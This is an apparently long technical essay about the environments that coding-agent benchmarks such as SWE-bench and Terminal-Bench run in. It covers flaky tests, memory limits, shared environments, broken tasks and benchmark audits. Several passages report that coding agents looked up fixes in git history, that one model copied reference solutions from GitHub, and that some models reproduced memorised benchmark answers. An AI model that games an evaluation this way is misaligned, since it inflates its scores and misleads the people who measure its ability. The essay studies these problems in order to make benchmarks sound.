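It would take 29 runs to catch the 10% test with a probability of at least 95%.

*BeyondSWE* runs the tests five times and discards any task whose results differ between runs. If it makes five runs before the reference patch and five after, a pass-to-pass test that randomly fails in 10% of runs has only a 35% chance of passing all ten.

*SWE-Bench++* builds and starts each environment three times, then runs the tests with the reference patch in three separate containers. The repeated builds detect an installation that fails at random, but three builds close together won't reveal drift that takes months.

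Even rare failures matter when a task has many tests. The median SWE-bench task has 52 required tests. If each test failed independently in one run out of a thousand, a correct patch would fail about 5% of the time. There would still be a 77% chance that five complete checks showed no failures.

The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that flakiness depends on the execution environment as well as the test's code. A `tidebook` test that allows the database one second to respond may pass a thousand times on a builder's idle machine but fail often on a busy grading server. Five runs on the builder's machine would therefore be little help in predicting failures on the server. The same paper finds that programs that detect flaky tests from their code have benefited from shortcuts in their benchmarks, so these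 programs are a poor replacement for repeated runs.

### What the image does not contain

A test result can depend on things other than the files in an image, such as the clock. Suppose `tidebook` rejects readings dated in the future, and a test checks this with a reading dated 1 January 2027. The test passes throughout 2026 and fails from then on, because the container uses the host machine's clock. All five repeated runs would pass if they took place on the same afternoon in 2026. Builders can catch such tests by running them with the clock set a few years ahead, and prevent the failure by giving each run a fixed date.

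Network access can also change test results, as the tasks from sphinx and requests show. The simplest defence is to disconnect the container from the network while the builders check the task. Any test that needs the internet then fails with the reference patch, and the builders can remove the test or provide a local substitute for what it needs. The grader has to disconnect the container too, so that the tests run under the same conditions as during the check.

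Containers also share the host's kernel. In another tokio task, a test closes a connection and expects an error, but the kernel in Poolside's system did not report the closure as expected, so the test failed every time, even on unmodified code. Poolside changed the test to accept the other result. In a task from MicroPython, a small version of Python for microcontrollers, a loop kept other threads from running until the program stalled. Replacing an empty instruction in the loop with a zero-second pause fixed the problem.

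SWE-bench's ready-made images are for x86-64 processors, the usual type in servers. Its instructions tell users with ARM processors, such as those in recent Macs, to build the images locally. A local build installs the packages available that day, so these users lose the protection of a stored image. Epoch AI provides 1,819 images for ARM but had not tested them when it announced the registry.

### Memory and time limits

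Two machines can run the same image with very different amounts of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how this affects results on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The company had noticed that its scores did not match the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors.

Container systems have one setting for the memory reserved for a container and another for the limit at which the system kills it. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory for each task, and Anthropic had used that amount for both settings. The system therefore killed any container that exceeded it, even briefly and even if the agent was close to a solution. The provider behind the public leaderboard let containers exceed the amount temporarily.

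Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict limits to no limits, keeping the model, the agent program and the tasks the same.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 5.8% | |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limits | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

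The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the setting had no effect. Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so most of the gain came from agents solving tasks in ways that were not possible with fewer resources.

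In the task `bn-fit-modify`, which involves fitting a statistical model, some language models begin by installing several large Python packages. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models implement the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours the second approach, and the right limit depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

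Anthropic also tested 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each and found that providing five times the normal memory raised the score by 1.54 points. A smaller effect is plausible because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources, but the post reports no significance test.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the reserved amount and the kill limit separately, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but not so far that the score changes. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the reserved amount met this condition. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match. By this standard, Poolside's setup is hard to compare with others because it gave every Terminal-Bench task 32 processor cores, 48 GB of memory and three hours, which prevents many crashes but may also make some tasks easier.

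Time limits raise the same problem, since a slow machine can turn a correct solution into a timeout. Running more tasks in parallel can also cause timeouts, even on good hardware. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* recommends about six parallel tasks on a machine with eight cores and warns that running too many slows the evaluation. Anthropic has also seen scores vary with the time of day, though it has not measured the effect. The cause may be that the language model responds more slowly when demand is high.

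Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method for setting resources and gives agents eight hours per task. Current leading models rarely or never reach that limit.

### Checking again after release

Every month, a maintainer could rerun the reference patches, which never change, and investigate any task that stops passing. Coding agents are much less suitable for this because their results vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

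After a repair, users need to know which old scores remain valid. Terminal-Bench now shows this in its version numbers. A change to the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means agents must attempt the tasks again, for instance because more memory is now available. A change to the second number means existing solutions only need regrading. A change to the third means the old results still count.

Terminal-Bench puts pinning a changeable dependency in the third group. That is reasonable if the maintainers add the pin before the dependency changes. If they add it afterwards, some agents may already have worked with the broken version, and their old scores should not count without a new run.

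## Reusing environments across many tasks

Giving every task its own environment takes a lot of time, money and hardware. In *Change2Task*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that separate environments for 900 tasks took an average of 3.6 hours each to set up and 6.2 GB each to store. They estimated that building the 45,320 environments in *daVinci-Env* cost about $891,000, or almost $20 each. Guo and colleagues found that a single machine could handle only 10 to 15 builds at once, so they moved to a cluster that could run over 1,000.

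Running a build agent afresh for every task increases the cost of model calls. Badertdinov and colleagues ran their agent once for each of 21,692 repositories, which cost about $1,900. At the same price per run, running it for each of their 583,809 candidate tasks would have cost about $51,000.

Much of this work would be repetitive, because a project's code may change daily while its dependencies stay the same for months. Suppose `tidebook` accepted 20 pull requests between March and June 2022, and none needed a new package or system library. One environment should serve all 20 tasks, as long as the harness puts the right commit into it before each run.

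*SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea as a fixed rule, with one environment per repository for each calendar quarter. Each environment's image contains Python and the installed packages but not the project's code. At the start of each run, the system copies the right commit into a working folder, so an agent's edits can't affect another task. If the shared image doesn't build or doesn't suit a commit, the system builds an environment for that commit alone. The environments for 102,582 candidate tasks took up 639 GB. The paper estimates that a separate image for each task would have required 30.8 TB in total, assuming 300 MB per image.

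### Adapting an environment that already works

Projects don't change their dependencies at the end of each quarter, so a fixed rule will sometimes pick an environment that lacks something. MEnvAgent can repair the environment it picks. It keeps a pool of verified environments and tries these before its usual loop of planning, execution and verification:

1. It looks for environments from the same version of the repository. If there are none, it considers all the repository's environments.
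2. It chooses one that is newer than the target commit but as close to it in time as possible.
3. An agent writes the test configuration T for the new task, and another runs the tests there with the reference patch applied.
4. If the tests pass, MEnvAgent uses the environment unchanged.
5. If they fail, an agent writes a few extra commands, ΔP, to add what is missing, and the tests run again.
6. If the tests still fail, MEnvAgent builds an environment from a base image.

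In Guo and colleagues' notation, the repaired environment is:

S_new = δ(S_sim, ΔP)

This has the same form as S = δ(B, P), but it starts from a similar finished environment, S_sim, instead of a base image.

If the pool holds `tidebook` environments from January, June and December 2022, a task from March gets the June one, because newer environments usually still support what older code needs. A growing project also tends to add packages, so the January environment is more likely to lack one the task needs.

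In the Home Assistant case, where the verification agent had found that `pyrainbird` was missing, another agent, EnvPatchAgent, wrote the repair. It first looked at how the original build script installed packages. The script used pip inside a conda environment, so the repair does the same:

```bash
set -euxo pipefail
source /opt/miniconda3/etc/profile.d/conda.sh
conda activate testbed
pip install pyrainbird
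```

The tests then passed. But the last line doesn't pin a version, and to rebuild this environment a maintainer has to run the original script and then the repair script. Repairing an already repaired environment would make this worse, but in the published algorithm only environments built from scratch enter the pool.

### How much reuse helps

Guo and colleagues tested reuse on Python projects, with ten tasks per repository and the model Kimi-K2:

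| Version of MEnvAgent | Reuse succeeded | Tests pass with the reference patch | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse with repairs | 39.0% | 59.0% | 2,314 seconds |
| Reuse without repairs | 25.0% | 52.0% | 2,777 seconds |
| No reuse | 0% | 40.5% | 4,283 seconds |

Reuse with repairs cut the time by 46%. It also raised the success rate by 18.5 percentage points, and 11.5 of those points came from using old environments unchanged. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of resolving dependencies from scratch. In an environment that works for one commit, problems such as version conflicts are already resolved, and an agent might fail to solve them a second time. Part of the gain may also come from the extra attempt, since MEnvAgent can still make its normal five attempts if reuse fails.

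These are rates for passing tests, not fail-to-pass rates, so they don't show how many more usable tasks reuse produced.

Reuse also requires earlier environments to draw on. It almost never succeeded with one task per repository, and its success rate rose steadily as the number of tasks per repository grew to ten.

A second test covered ten languages, with four repositories per language and five tasks per repository. Reuse raised the pass rate from 38.0% to 46.5% and reduced the average time from 5,025 to 4,069 seconds. The gain may be smaller than in the first test because each repository had half as many tasks and the test included languages whose projects are harder to build. Reuse succeeded on 30% of the Python and Ruby tasks but only 10% of the C tasks. The pass rate rose in all ten languages, but each language had only 20 tasks, so one more passing task raises its rate by five percentage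 points.

### Discarding tasks that do not fit

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* describes a simpler method. A build agent constructs environments for at most ten pull requests per repository. The pipeline tests every other pull request in the environment whose pull request number is closest to its own, since the numbers roughly track time. If `tidebook` has environments for pull requests 40 and 90, the pipeline tests number 57 in the environment for number 40. If the tests fail, it discards the pull request without attempting a repair.

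The result is 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories. At ten environments per repository, there are at most 52,000 environments, so at least 48,000 tasks use an environment made for a different pull request.

With six million pull requests to choose from, the builders can lose many and still have plenty of tasks. But reusing environments tends to exclude pull requests that need new packages. Suppose pull request 57 adds tide charts and needs the plotting library matplotlib. The environment for pull request 40 doesn't have matplotlib, so the new test fails there even with the reference patch, and the task is discarded, whereas MEnvAgent could have installed the package.

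A collection made this way probably has too few tasks that add or upgrade dependencies, and too few from projects whose dependencies change often. Very active projects may also lose a larger share of their tasks, because ten environments have to cover thousands of pull requests.

Other large collections share less, or share something other than a finished environment:

| Source | Size | Repositories | What the tasks share |
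|---|---|---|---|
| *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* | 100,000 tasks | 5,200 | Up to ten environments per repository |
| Badertdinov and colleagues | 32,079 tasks | 3,617 | One set of installation and test commands per repository |
| Zhang and colleagues | Over 30,000 environments | Over 15,000 | Earlier Dockerfiles and test scripts, as examples |
| Liang and colleagues | 2,308 tasks | 311 | One environment per repository and quarter |

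Zhang and colleagues used DockSmith to build environments in more than 20 languages. They have only about two environments per repository, so there is little to share within a project. Their pipeline therefore gives its agents verified Dockerfiles and test scripts from other projects as examples. The agents may find a solution in these examples, but they still have to install everything.

Badertdinov and colleagues have their agent work out the commands on each repository's latest task, then use those commands to build a separate image for every task in the repository. Reusing the commands also let them release more than 120,000 additional tasks from pull requests without a linked issue. But the images for the main 32,079 tasks take up 26.4 TiB, and commands that work on the latest commit may not work on one from years earlier.

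They also excluded many projects by trying each repository only once, since only about 20% of these attempts succeeded. In a separate trial on 103 repositories, their best agent succeeded on 27.1% at the first attempt and on 62.7% at least once in ten attempts. More attempts would therefore probably have let them include many of the excluded projects, but would have required more compute.

The 2,308 tasks that Liang and colleagues kept come from 311 of the 3,971 repositories they started with. Most candidates were excluded because the pull request did not improve any test result, which has nothing to do with the environment. Another 20.8% failed while running the tests, and only 2.5% failed during setup. The shared environments may have suited fewer commits than the low setup figure suggests, because a missing package may cause an error only when the tests run.

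Repairs don't remove the bias either. In the dataset that Guo and colleagues built with MEnvAgent, Java's share falls from 10% of the candidate pool to 1% of the 3,005 tasks. Rust's share rises from 6% to 26%, so ease of building is probably not the only cause.

### Sharing layers instead of whole environments

Tasks can also share storage while keeping separate environments, because Docker stores identical layers only once across images. SWE-bench builds its images in three levels. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified share one Ubuntu base layer and 63 environment layers, so each environment layer serves about eight tasks on average. Only the instance layer, which holds the code, is separate for each task. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) describes the same three levels.

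Even so, the images took up 240 GiB. LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025) traces this mainly to the instance layers. Each holds a full copy of a repository, often a few hundred megabytes, and Docker stores every copy separately even when two differ by only a few files.

LogicStar sorted each repository's tasks by date and stored only the changes from one task to the next, in a chain of Docker layers. Docker allows at most 125 layers per image, so Django's tasks needed two chains. Git packs a project's history into large compressed files, and a new pack counts as an entirely new file, so LogicStar split the history into one small pack per task. It also deleted leftover installers and caches. The images shrank to 31 GiB, or 5 GiB as a compressed archive.

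Coding agents have looked up solutions in the git history. Storing only the latest version of each repository and using git to restore older commits would have been simpler, but it would have given agents access to the later commits, which include the fixes.

The order of lines in a Dockerfile also affects how much Docker can reuse. In the original `tidebook` Dockerfile, `COPY . .` comes before `pip install`. Any change to the code therefore forces Docker to install all the packages again. This order avoids that:

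```dockerfile
COPY requirements.txt .
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
COPY . .
```

Docker now repeats the installation only if `requirements.txt` or an earlier line changes. *daVinci-Env* similarly instructs its build agent to put stable layers first. Its pipeline also keeps ready-made base images for each Python version, which prevents many of the network timeouts that interrupt builds.

### When a newer environment changes the result

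An environment from a later commit can hide the bug that a task is about. Suppose an old version of a date library rejects dates in the format that `tidebook` uses, and `tidebook`'s maintainer fixed this by changing the format. If the library's next release accepts both formats, the new test passes in the newer environment even on the old code, so the coding agent would have nothing to fix.

A newer environment can also create a failure. If the library's next release removed a function that `tidebook` calls, the tests fail both with and without the reference patch. If the reference patch happens to replace that function, the task looks valid but is unfair, as with `imp` and Python 3.12.

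Builders therefore have to repeat the fail-to-pass check for every task, even when the same image has already passed it for another. Guo and colleagues run each task's tests with and without the reference patch, as does the pipeline in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*. This removes tasks whose tests don't expose the bug or fail even with the patch, but a pipeline that compares results test by test can still lose pass-to-pass tests without the builder noticing. Builders could catch this by counting the passing tests at the commit the environment was built for and checking for a sudden drop at the other commits.

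Four doctoral students checked 100 random tasks from *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* and judged 94 to be valid, with a correct environment, tests and description. That is a good result for a collection that shares so many environments, but a sample of 100 is compatible with a fault rate of about 3% to 12%, or 3,000 to 12,000 faulty tasks across the collection.

Qi and colleagues avoid building old environments by recreating old tasks in a recent version of the repository that already builds. They undo an old pull request in the recent code and ask the coding agent to restore the missing fix or feature. They keep the task only if its tests pass on the recent version, fail after the change is undone, and pass again after a repair. With 388 environments for 900 tasks, the average setup time fell from 3.6 to 1.5 hours and storage from 6.2 to 1.8 GB. Total spending fell by only 10.8%, partly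 because undoing the old changes often required a language model.

Four coding agents attempted the historical and modern versions of each task, and their solve rate was 41.1% on each. In 89.7% of the paired attempts, the agent solved both versions or failed both. Some of the disagreement is probably chance, since an agent can also succeed once and fail once on the same version.

Some pull requests depend too heavily on old code to be moved. Qi and colleagues could not convert 230 of their 1,130 candidates, but RepoLaunch got 195 of these running in environments for their original commits.

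## How environment faults change coding-agent scores

Some faulty tasks get past the checks that builders use. Four doctoral students rejected six of the 100 tasks sampled in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*. How much such tasks change a coding agent's score depends partly on how good the agent is.

### The arithmetic of a faulty benchmark

Let b be the share of tasks that reject every patch. The `tidebook` task would be one of them if `test_save` is a required test and nothing starts the database server. Let a be the share of tasks that accept every patch, as happens with a test script that exits with code zero before running any tests. On the other tasks the verdict is right, and the agent solves a share p of them. Its observed score s is:

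s = (1 − a − b)p + a

The first term comes from tasks that the agent really solved, and the second from tasks that any patch would have passed.

Suppose a is zero and 25 of a benchmark's 500 tasks reject every patch, so b is 5%. A perfect agent then scores 95%. In general, the highest possible score is 1 − b.

| True success rate p | Observed score | All failures | Share of failures due to broken tasks |
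|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 70% | 66.5% | 33.5% | 15% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 5.9% | 84% |

The last column is b divided by the total failure rate, 1 − s. The number of broken tasks is the same in every row, but a better agent fails fewer of the working tasks, so broken tasks make up a larger share of its failures. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of a widely used benchmark.

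Broken tasks also shrink the gaps between agents. If two agents have true success rates p₁ and p₂, their observed scores differ by:

(1 − a − b)(p₁ − p₂)

A true gap of 4 points shrinks to 3.8 when b is 5% and to 2.8 when b is 30%. The agents' order stays the same, but a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from random variation between runs.

Tasks that accept every patch raise weak agents' scores most. If 5% of tasks accept every patch and the rest work correctly, an agent with a true success rate of 50% scores 52.5%, while one with a true rate of 90% scores 90.5%. If another 5% reject every patch, the stronger agent scores 86%, but the weaker one scores exactly 50%, its true rate, even though a tenth of the tasks give the same result for any patch. A plausible score is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark is sound.

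The formula treats every task as either passed or failed, but some benchmarks give partial credit. SWE-Milestone has 98 graded milestones in seven repositories, according to *MemTrace* (2026). According to *Spine* (2026), the benchmark's official score is the harmonic mean of recall (how much of the new functionality passes its tests) and precision (how well the agent avoids breaking old behaviour). If a missing library breaks one of a milestone's ten tests of new functionality, an agent that does everything right has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 1, so it scores 2 × 0.9 × 1 / 1.9, or about 95%. It would score zero if a milestone counted only when all its tests passed. Partial credit reduces the effect of a single broken test, but the agent keeps working in the same repository, so a missing library could affect several milestones.

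### When faults depend on the task or the agent

The formula gives the score the agent would have had on a repaired benchmark only if the broken tasks are as difficult as the others. Suppose the agent would solve a share q of the broken tasks after repair. If a is zero, the faults lower its score by b × q. When b is 5%, the loss is 4.5 points if q is 90%, but 2.5 points if the broken tasks are hard and q is only 50%. Deleting hard broken tasks instead of repairing them would also make the benchmark easier.

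Some evidence suggests that faults cluster in hard tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe the repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Of the repaired tasks, 19 were hard, seven medium and two easy.

The formula also assumes that the same tasks are broken for every agent. If they are not, a weaker agent can score higher than a stronger one. Suppose agent A has a true success rate of 90% but loses 6% of the tasks to faults, while agent B has a true success rate of 88% and loses 2%. Then A scores 84.6% and B scores 86.2%.

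Dan and colleagues found such a fault in a task from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. A correct patch also updates an example settings file, and the hidden test patch edits the same file. When an agent had already changed the file, the test patch no longer applied and the run failed. An agent that skipped this part of the work would have avoided the failure. Faults of this kind caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail on the original benchmark.

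The program that runs the model can also affect scores. In another experiment by Dan and colleagues, two of three agent programs gave the container a version of Node, which runs JavaScript, that differed from the grader's. If the agent rebuilt a compiled module with that version, the grader crashed on the module. This happened in 13 of 5,778 runs, far too few to change a ranking, but each crash counted against the agent.

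Agent-dependent faults matter more when scores are close. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the top two entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard each solved 396 tasks, and that six more were within 14 tasks of them.

These faults are hard to notice from the score. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes four scoring errors, none of which raised an exception or produced an implausible number. They came from interactions between parts that were reasonable on their own, such as a benchmark's rule for ending a task and an agent program's way of closing a conversation. The researchers found each error only by recomputing the score from more detailed records.

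### Separating environment faults from bad patches

To estimate b, someone has to decide which failed runs were the environment's fault, and this can be difficult even with the full log. Liang and colleagues describe a task from pex, a tool that packs a Python program and its dependencies into one runnable file. The task's title is "Importing dependencies from a non-executable venv PEX breaks standard library imports". The agent edited `pex.py`, but the test `test_standard_library_is_included` still failed with this error:

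```text
ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'contextvars'
```

Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to the interpreter or the environment. `contextvars` has been part of Python's standard library since version 3.7, so a container with an older Python would not have it, and the test would fail whether or not the agent's edit was correct.

But the task is about broken imports from the standard library, so an incomplete fix might produce the same message. The pipeline also kept only tasks whose target tests passed on the project's merged version, which suggests the module was available in that run. Rerunning the reference patch in the container the agent used would help decide between the two explanations.

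Liang and colleagues attribute 2.4% of failed runs to the environment or the harness and 75.7% to the quality of the patch. Since 72.6% of all runs succeeded, the environment and harness failures amount to about 0.7% of all runs. That is reassuringly low, but the classification relies on signals that the pipeline already records. If a stopped database server makes a test fail in the ordinary way, the run is probably classified as a bad patch.

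Badertdinov and colleagues label the tasks instead of the runs. A language model reads the issue, the test patch and the reference patch, and assigns one main code:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The issue is clear and the tests match it |
| B1 | A correct fix may fail because of unrelated tests |
| B2 | The tests use names that the issue does not mention |
| B3 | Essential information is on an outside web page |
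| B4 | The issue does not make the expected behaviour clear |
| B5 | The reference patch has unrelated changes that the tests may need |
| B6 | The task requires specialist knowledge that the issue and repository do not supply |
| B7 | The reference patch contains tests |

The model's instructions label the B codes "environment preparation issues", but almost all of them are about the tests or the description. None covers a missing package or a stopped server, and the model could not detect either from the three texts it receives.

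To test the labels, Badertdinov and colleagues compared A tasks with B tasks that were similar in language and reference patch size. Five models each made three attempts at every task. They solved 26% to 34% of the A tasks at least once, but only 4% to 8% of the B tasks. The paper reports a sample of 60 tasks, but every published rate is a multiple of 2%, which fits groups of 50 better.

The labels clearly identify tasks that agents rarely solve. They don't show how many correct patches the tests rejected, because a vague issue also makes a correct patch harder to write.

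### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known evidence on faulty tasks comes from two OpenAI audits, and it also mostly concerns tests and descriptions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six software engineers examined each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found material faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

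The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. A task with an unfair test is very likely to meet that condition, so the figure does not represent the whole benchmark. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) also warns against applying the rate to the full benchmark.

Auditing only the tasks a model fails can greatly overstate how much of a benchmark is faulty. In an invented example, 80 of 500 tasks have unfair tests, and a model fails all 80 along with 60 of the 420 fair tasks. An auditor who looks only at the 140 failed tasks finds faults in 57% of them, although only 16% of the benchmark is faulty. The audited rate is therefore closer to the share of failures due to broken tasks, shown in the last column of the table above, than to b.

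The audit found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it examined (59.4%), so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, even if the other 362 have no faults.

Of the tasks OpenAI audited, 35.5% had what it calls narrow tests, which require a particular implementation. Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check functionality that the task description doesn't mention. The remaining faulty tasks, 5.1% of those audited, had various other problems.

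One example of a wide test is from SymPy, the algebra library. The original pull request fixed three separate issues in the function `nthroot_mod`, but the task describes only the last one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the solutions. It used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task over 15 turns, and each reproduced parts of the reference patch or the exact description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one reference patch exactly when given a short phrase from the issue.

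This leakage can let a model pass unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A model without knowledge of that name could write equally good code and fail.

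OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark whose public part has 731 tasks.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two separate reviews of 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious. In one, investigator agents with access to the repositories and environments examined the tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated from the two results that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

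This estimate covers the whole public benchmark, unlike the 59.4%. It may still be too low, because nobody in the second stage examined the 445 tasks that had passed the filter.

A "broken" task also doesn't necessarily reject every patch. If 30% of the tasks did, no model could score above 70%, but the best models had already reached 80.3%. This is partly because OpenAI's count includes tasks with weak tests, which accept incomplete patches. An agent may also pass an overly strict test by happening to make the same choice as the original developer.

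Some agents may have copied that developer's work. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When GitHub was blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

The main kinds of fault affect scores differently, and a run with the reference patch detects only some of them:

| Fault | Example | Effect on scores | Result with the reference patch |
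|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | A test in the access-control program teleport needs SoftHSM, which the image lacks | Too low | Fails |
| Narrow test | The tests import a function that the issue does not name | Too low | Passes |
| Incomplete description | The SymPy task describes one of three issues | Too low | Passes |
| Weak test | A flipt task accepts a cache that never returns anything | Too high | Passes |
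| Leaked solution | A model remembers `edit_only` | Too high for some models | Passes |

OpenAI's four main categories for SWE-Bench Pro do not include environment faults. Dan and colleagues, who repaired the same benchmark, counted them separately. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The largest group was 247 tasks with defects in the environment or the grading setup, followed by 141 tasks with unstated requirements.

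The 247 repaired tasks did not necessarily give wrong verdicts. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to run only the required tests instead of the whole suite. Running fewer tests prevents timeouts and memory failures, but many of these tasks may have worked most of the time before the change. Each task is listed only under its main repair, so the categories understate how often faults occurred together.

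### Why the reference patch cannot reveal an unstated name

pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool that draws diagrams of classes. A user asked for the diagrams to show the types that programmers write next to their variables. The developer who added this put part of the work into a new function, `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name. The issue never mentions the function.

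As with `to_bool` in the attrs task, an agent that chooses another name fails even if its diagrams are right. The task still meets the fail-to-pass condition, and a builder could rebuild the image and repeat both runs many times with the same result.

A run with the reference patch shows that at least one patch can pass the tests, but in a fair task every correct patch can pass. The reference patch is especially unsuitable for checking this because it comes from the same pull request as the tests, so it already contains any name or value they require.

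SWE-bench searches the first run for import errors to remove such tasks, but this one got through. The search also can't catch tasks where the unstated detail is a value. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, where a form field for dates crashed when someone entered an extremely large year. The issue's only requirement is that the field not crash, but the test requires it to return the text `0-0-0`. A patch that returns the user's original input, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

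Benchmarks can hide their tests as long as they don't hide requirements, a distinction made in *Relic* (2026). If a description asks a program to read JSON and CSV files, a hidden test may use any valid JSON file, even an unusual one, but it should not require the program to read YAML files.

To find hidden requirements, someone must compare the tests with the description or write a second solution without knowing the first. Dan and colleagues did both. After an engineer corrected a description, a colleague who had not seen the original task or the reference patch wrote a solution using only the corrected text. The correction went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

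They also let strong agents attempt every task and examined the failures. In a task from vuls, a security scanner, the instructions were to use the name of an application's folder. Agents returned `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. They flagged 39 tasks this way that a comparison of the texts had missed.

Aggarwal and Hu automated the comparison with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model reads a task's description and tests and judges whether the tests would reject some reasonable, correct patch. The method flags a task only if both models judge that they would. It caught 89% of the tasks whose tests human reviewers had already found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be fair. On the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro.

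The 30 best entries on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Part of this gap could reflect difficulty, as with the labels from Badertdinov and colleagues. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a language model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of the new behaviour; 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% passed, so some of the 61% passed only because the tests were weaker.

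### How repairs change scores and rankings

If every newly passing patch counted as a solution, each of those 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank, by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit, since a loosened test may also accept wrong patches. But even much smaller gains could reorder a leaderboard where eight entries are within 14 tasks of each other.

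The repairs to Terminal-Bench changed the order less. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. The new scores roughly followed this line, in percentage points:

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

Many of the 28 repaired tasks must have been solvable before the repair, at least for some agents or in some runs. If all 28 had rejected every patch, only 61 of the 89 tasks would have worked, and by the formula at the start of this section each new score would be about 1.46 times the old one (89/61). An agent at 60% would then rise to 88%, whereas the line gives 64.5%.

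The gains were uneven. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 ended more than 7 points above the line and rose three places in the ranking. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower than before, probably because repairing a hard task does not help an agent that still can't solve it.

Only some of these changes come from the environment. A mismatch between the instructions and the tests affected 57% of the repaired tasks, changes in outside packages and services affected 43%, and unsuitable resources or settings affected 29%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some tasks had more than one fault.

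Scores on repaired benchmarks can also be very close to the maximum. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks remaining in SWE-Bench Pro V2, or 99.4%. If 5% of the tasks had still rejected every patch, those tasks would have caused about nine in ten of its failures. The repairs may account for some of the high score, because a description that states an exact value is easier to satisfy. The models may also have memorized the public solutions.

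### What a benchmark should publish

A reader can't tell from a score whether its failures came from the agent, the environment or the tests. The following records would make it possible to check:

| What to publish | Fault that it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Results of the reference patch for every task, with the date | Missing packages, stopped services, later drift |
| Results of an empty patch for every task | Tests and scripts that accept everything |
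| Results of repeated runs | Flaky tests |
| Image digests and build scripts | Different environments under the same name |
| Memory, time limits and number of parallel tasks | Failures caused by the machine |
| Full logs and the result of each required test | Parser errors and missing results |
| Results from regrading in a fresh container | Fake packages and other changes outside the patch |
| Results with several agent programs | Faults that affect only some agents |
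| A fairness review, with rates of agreement | Unstated names, values and functions |
| Network rules and records of what agents downloaded | Copied solutions |
| A list of excluded tasks and a version number | Scores that rest on different tasks or tests |

The first two checks need fewer resources because they don't run a coding agent. On all 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the reference patch passes and the empty patch fails. In the formula's terms, the passes show that no task rejected every patch in that run, and the failures show that no task accepted every patch. A task could still reject most correct patches.

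Benchmark maintainers should also rerun the reference solution after release. Buchanan and colleagues rely on this to detect drift because they found that low-cost language models were poor at recognising it from a task's files and past results.

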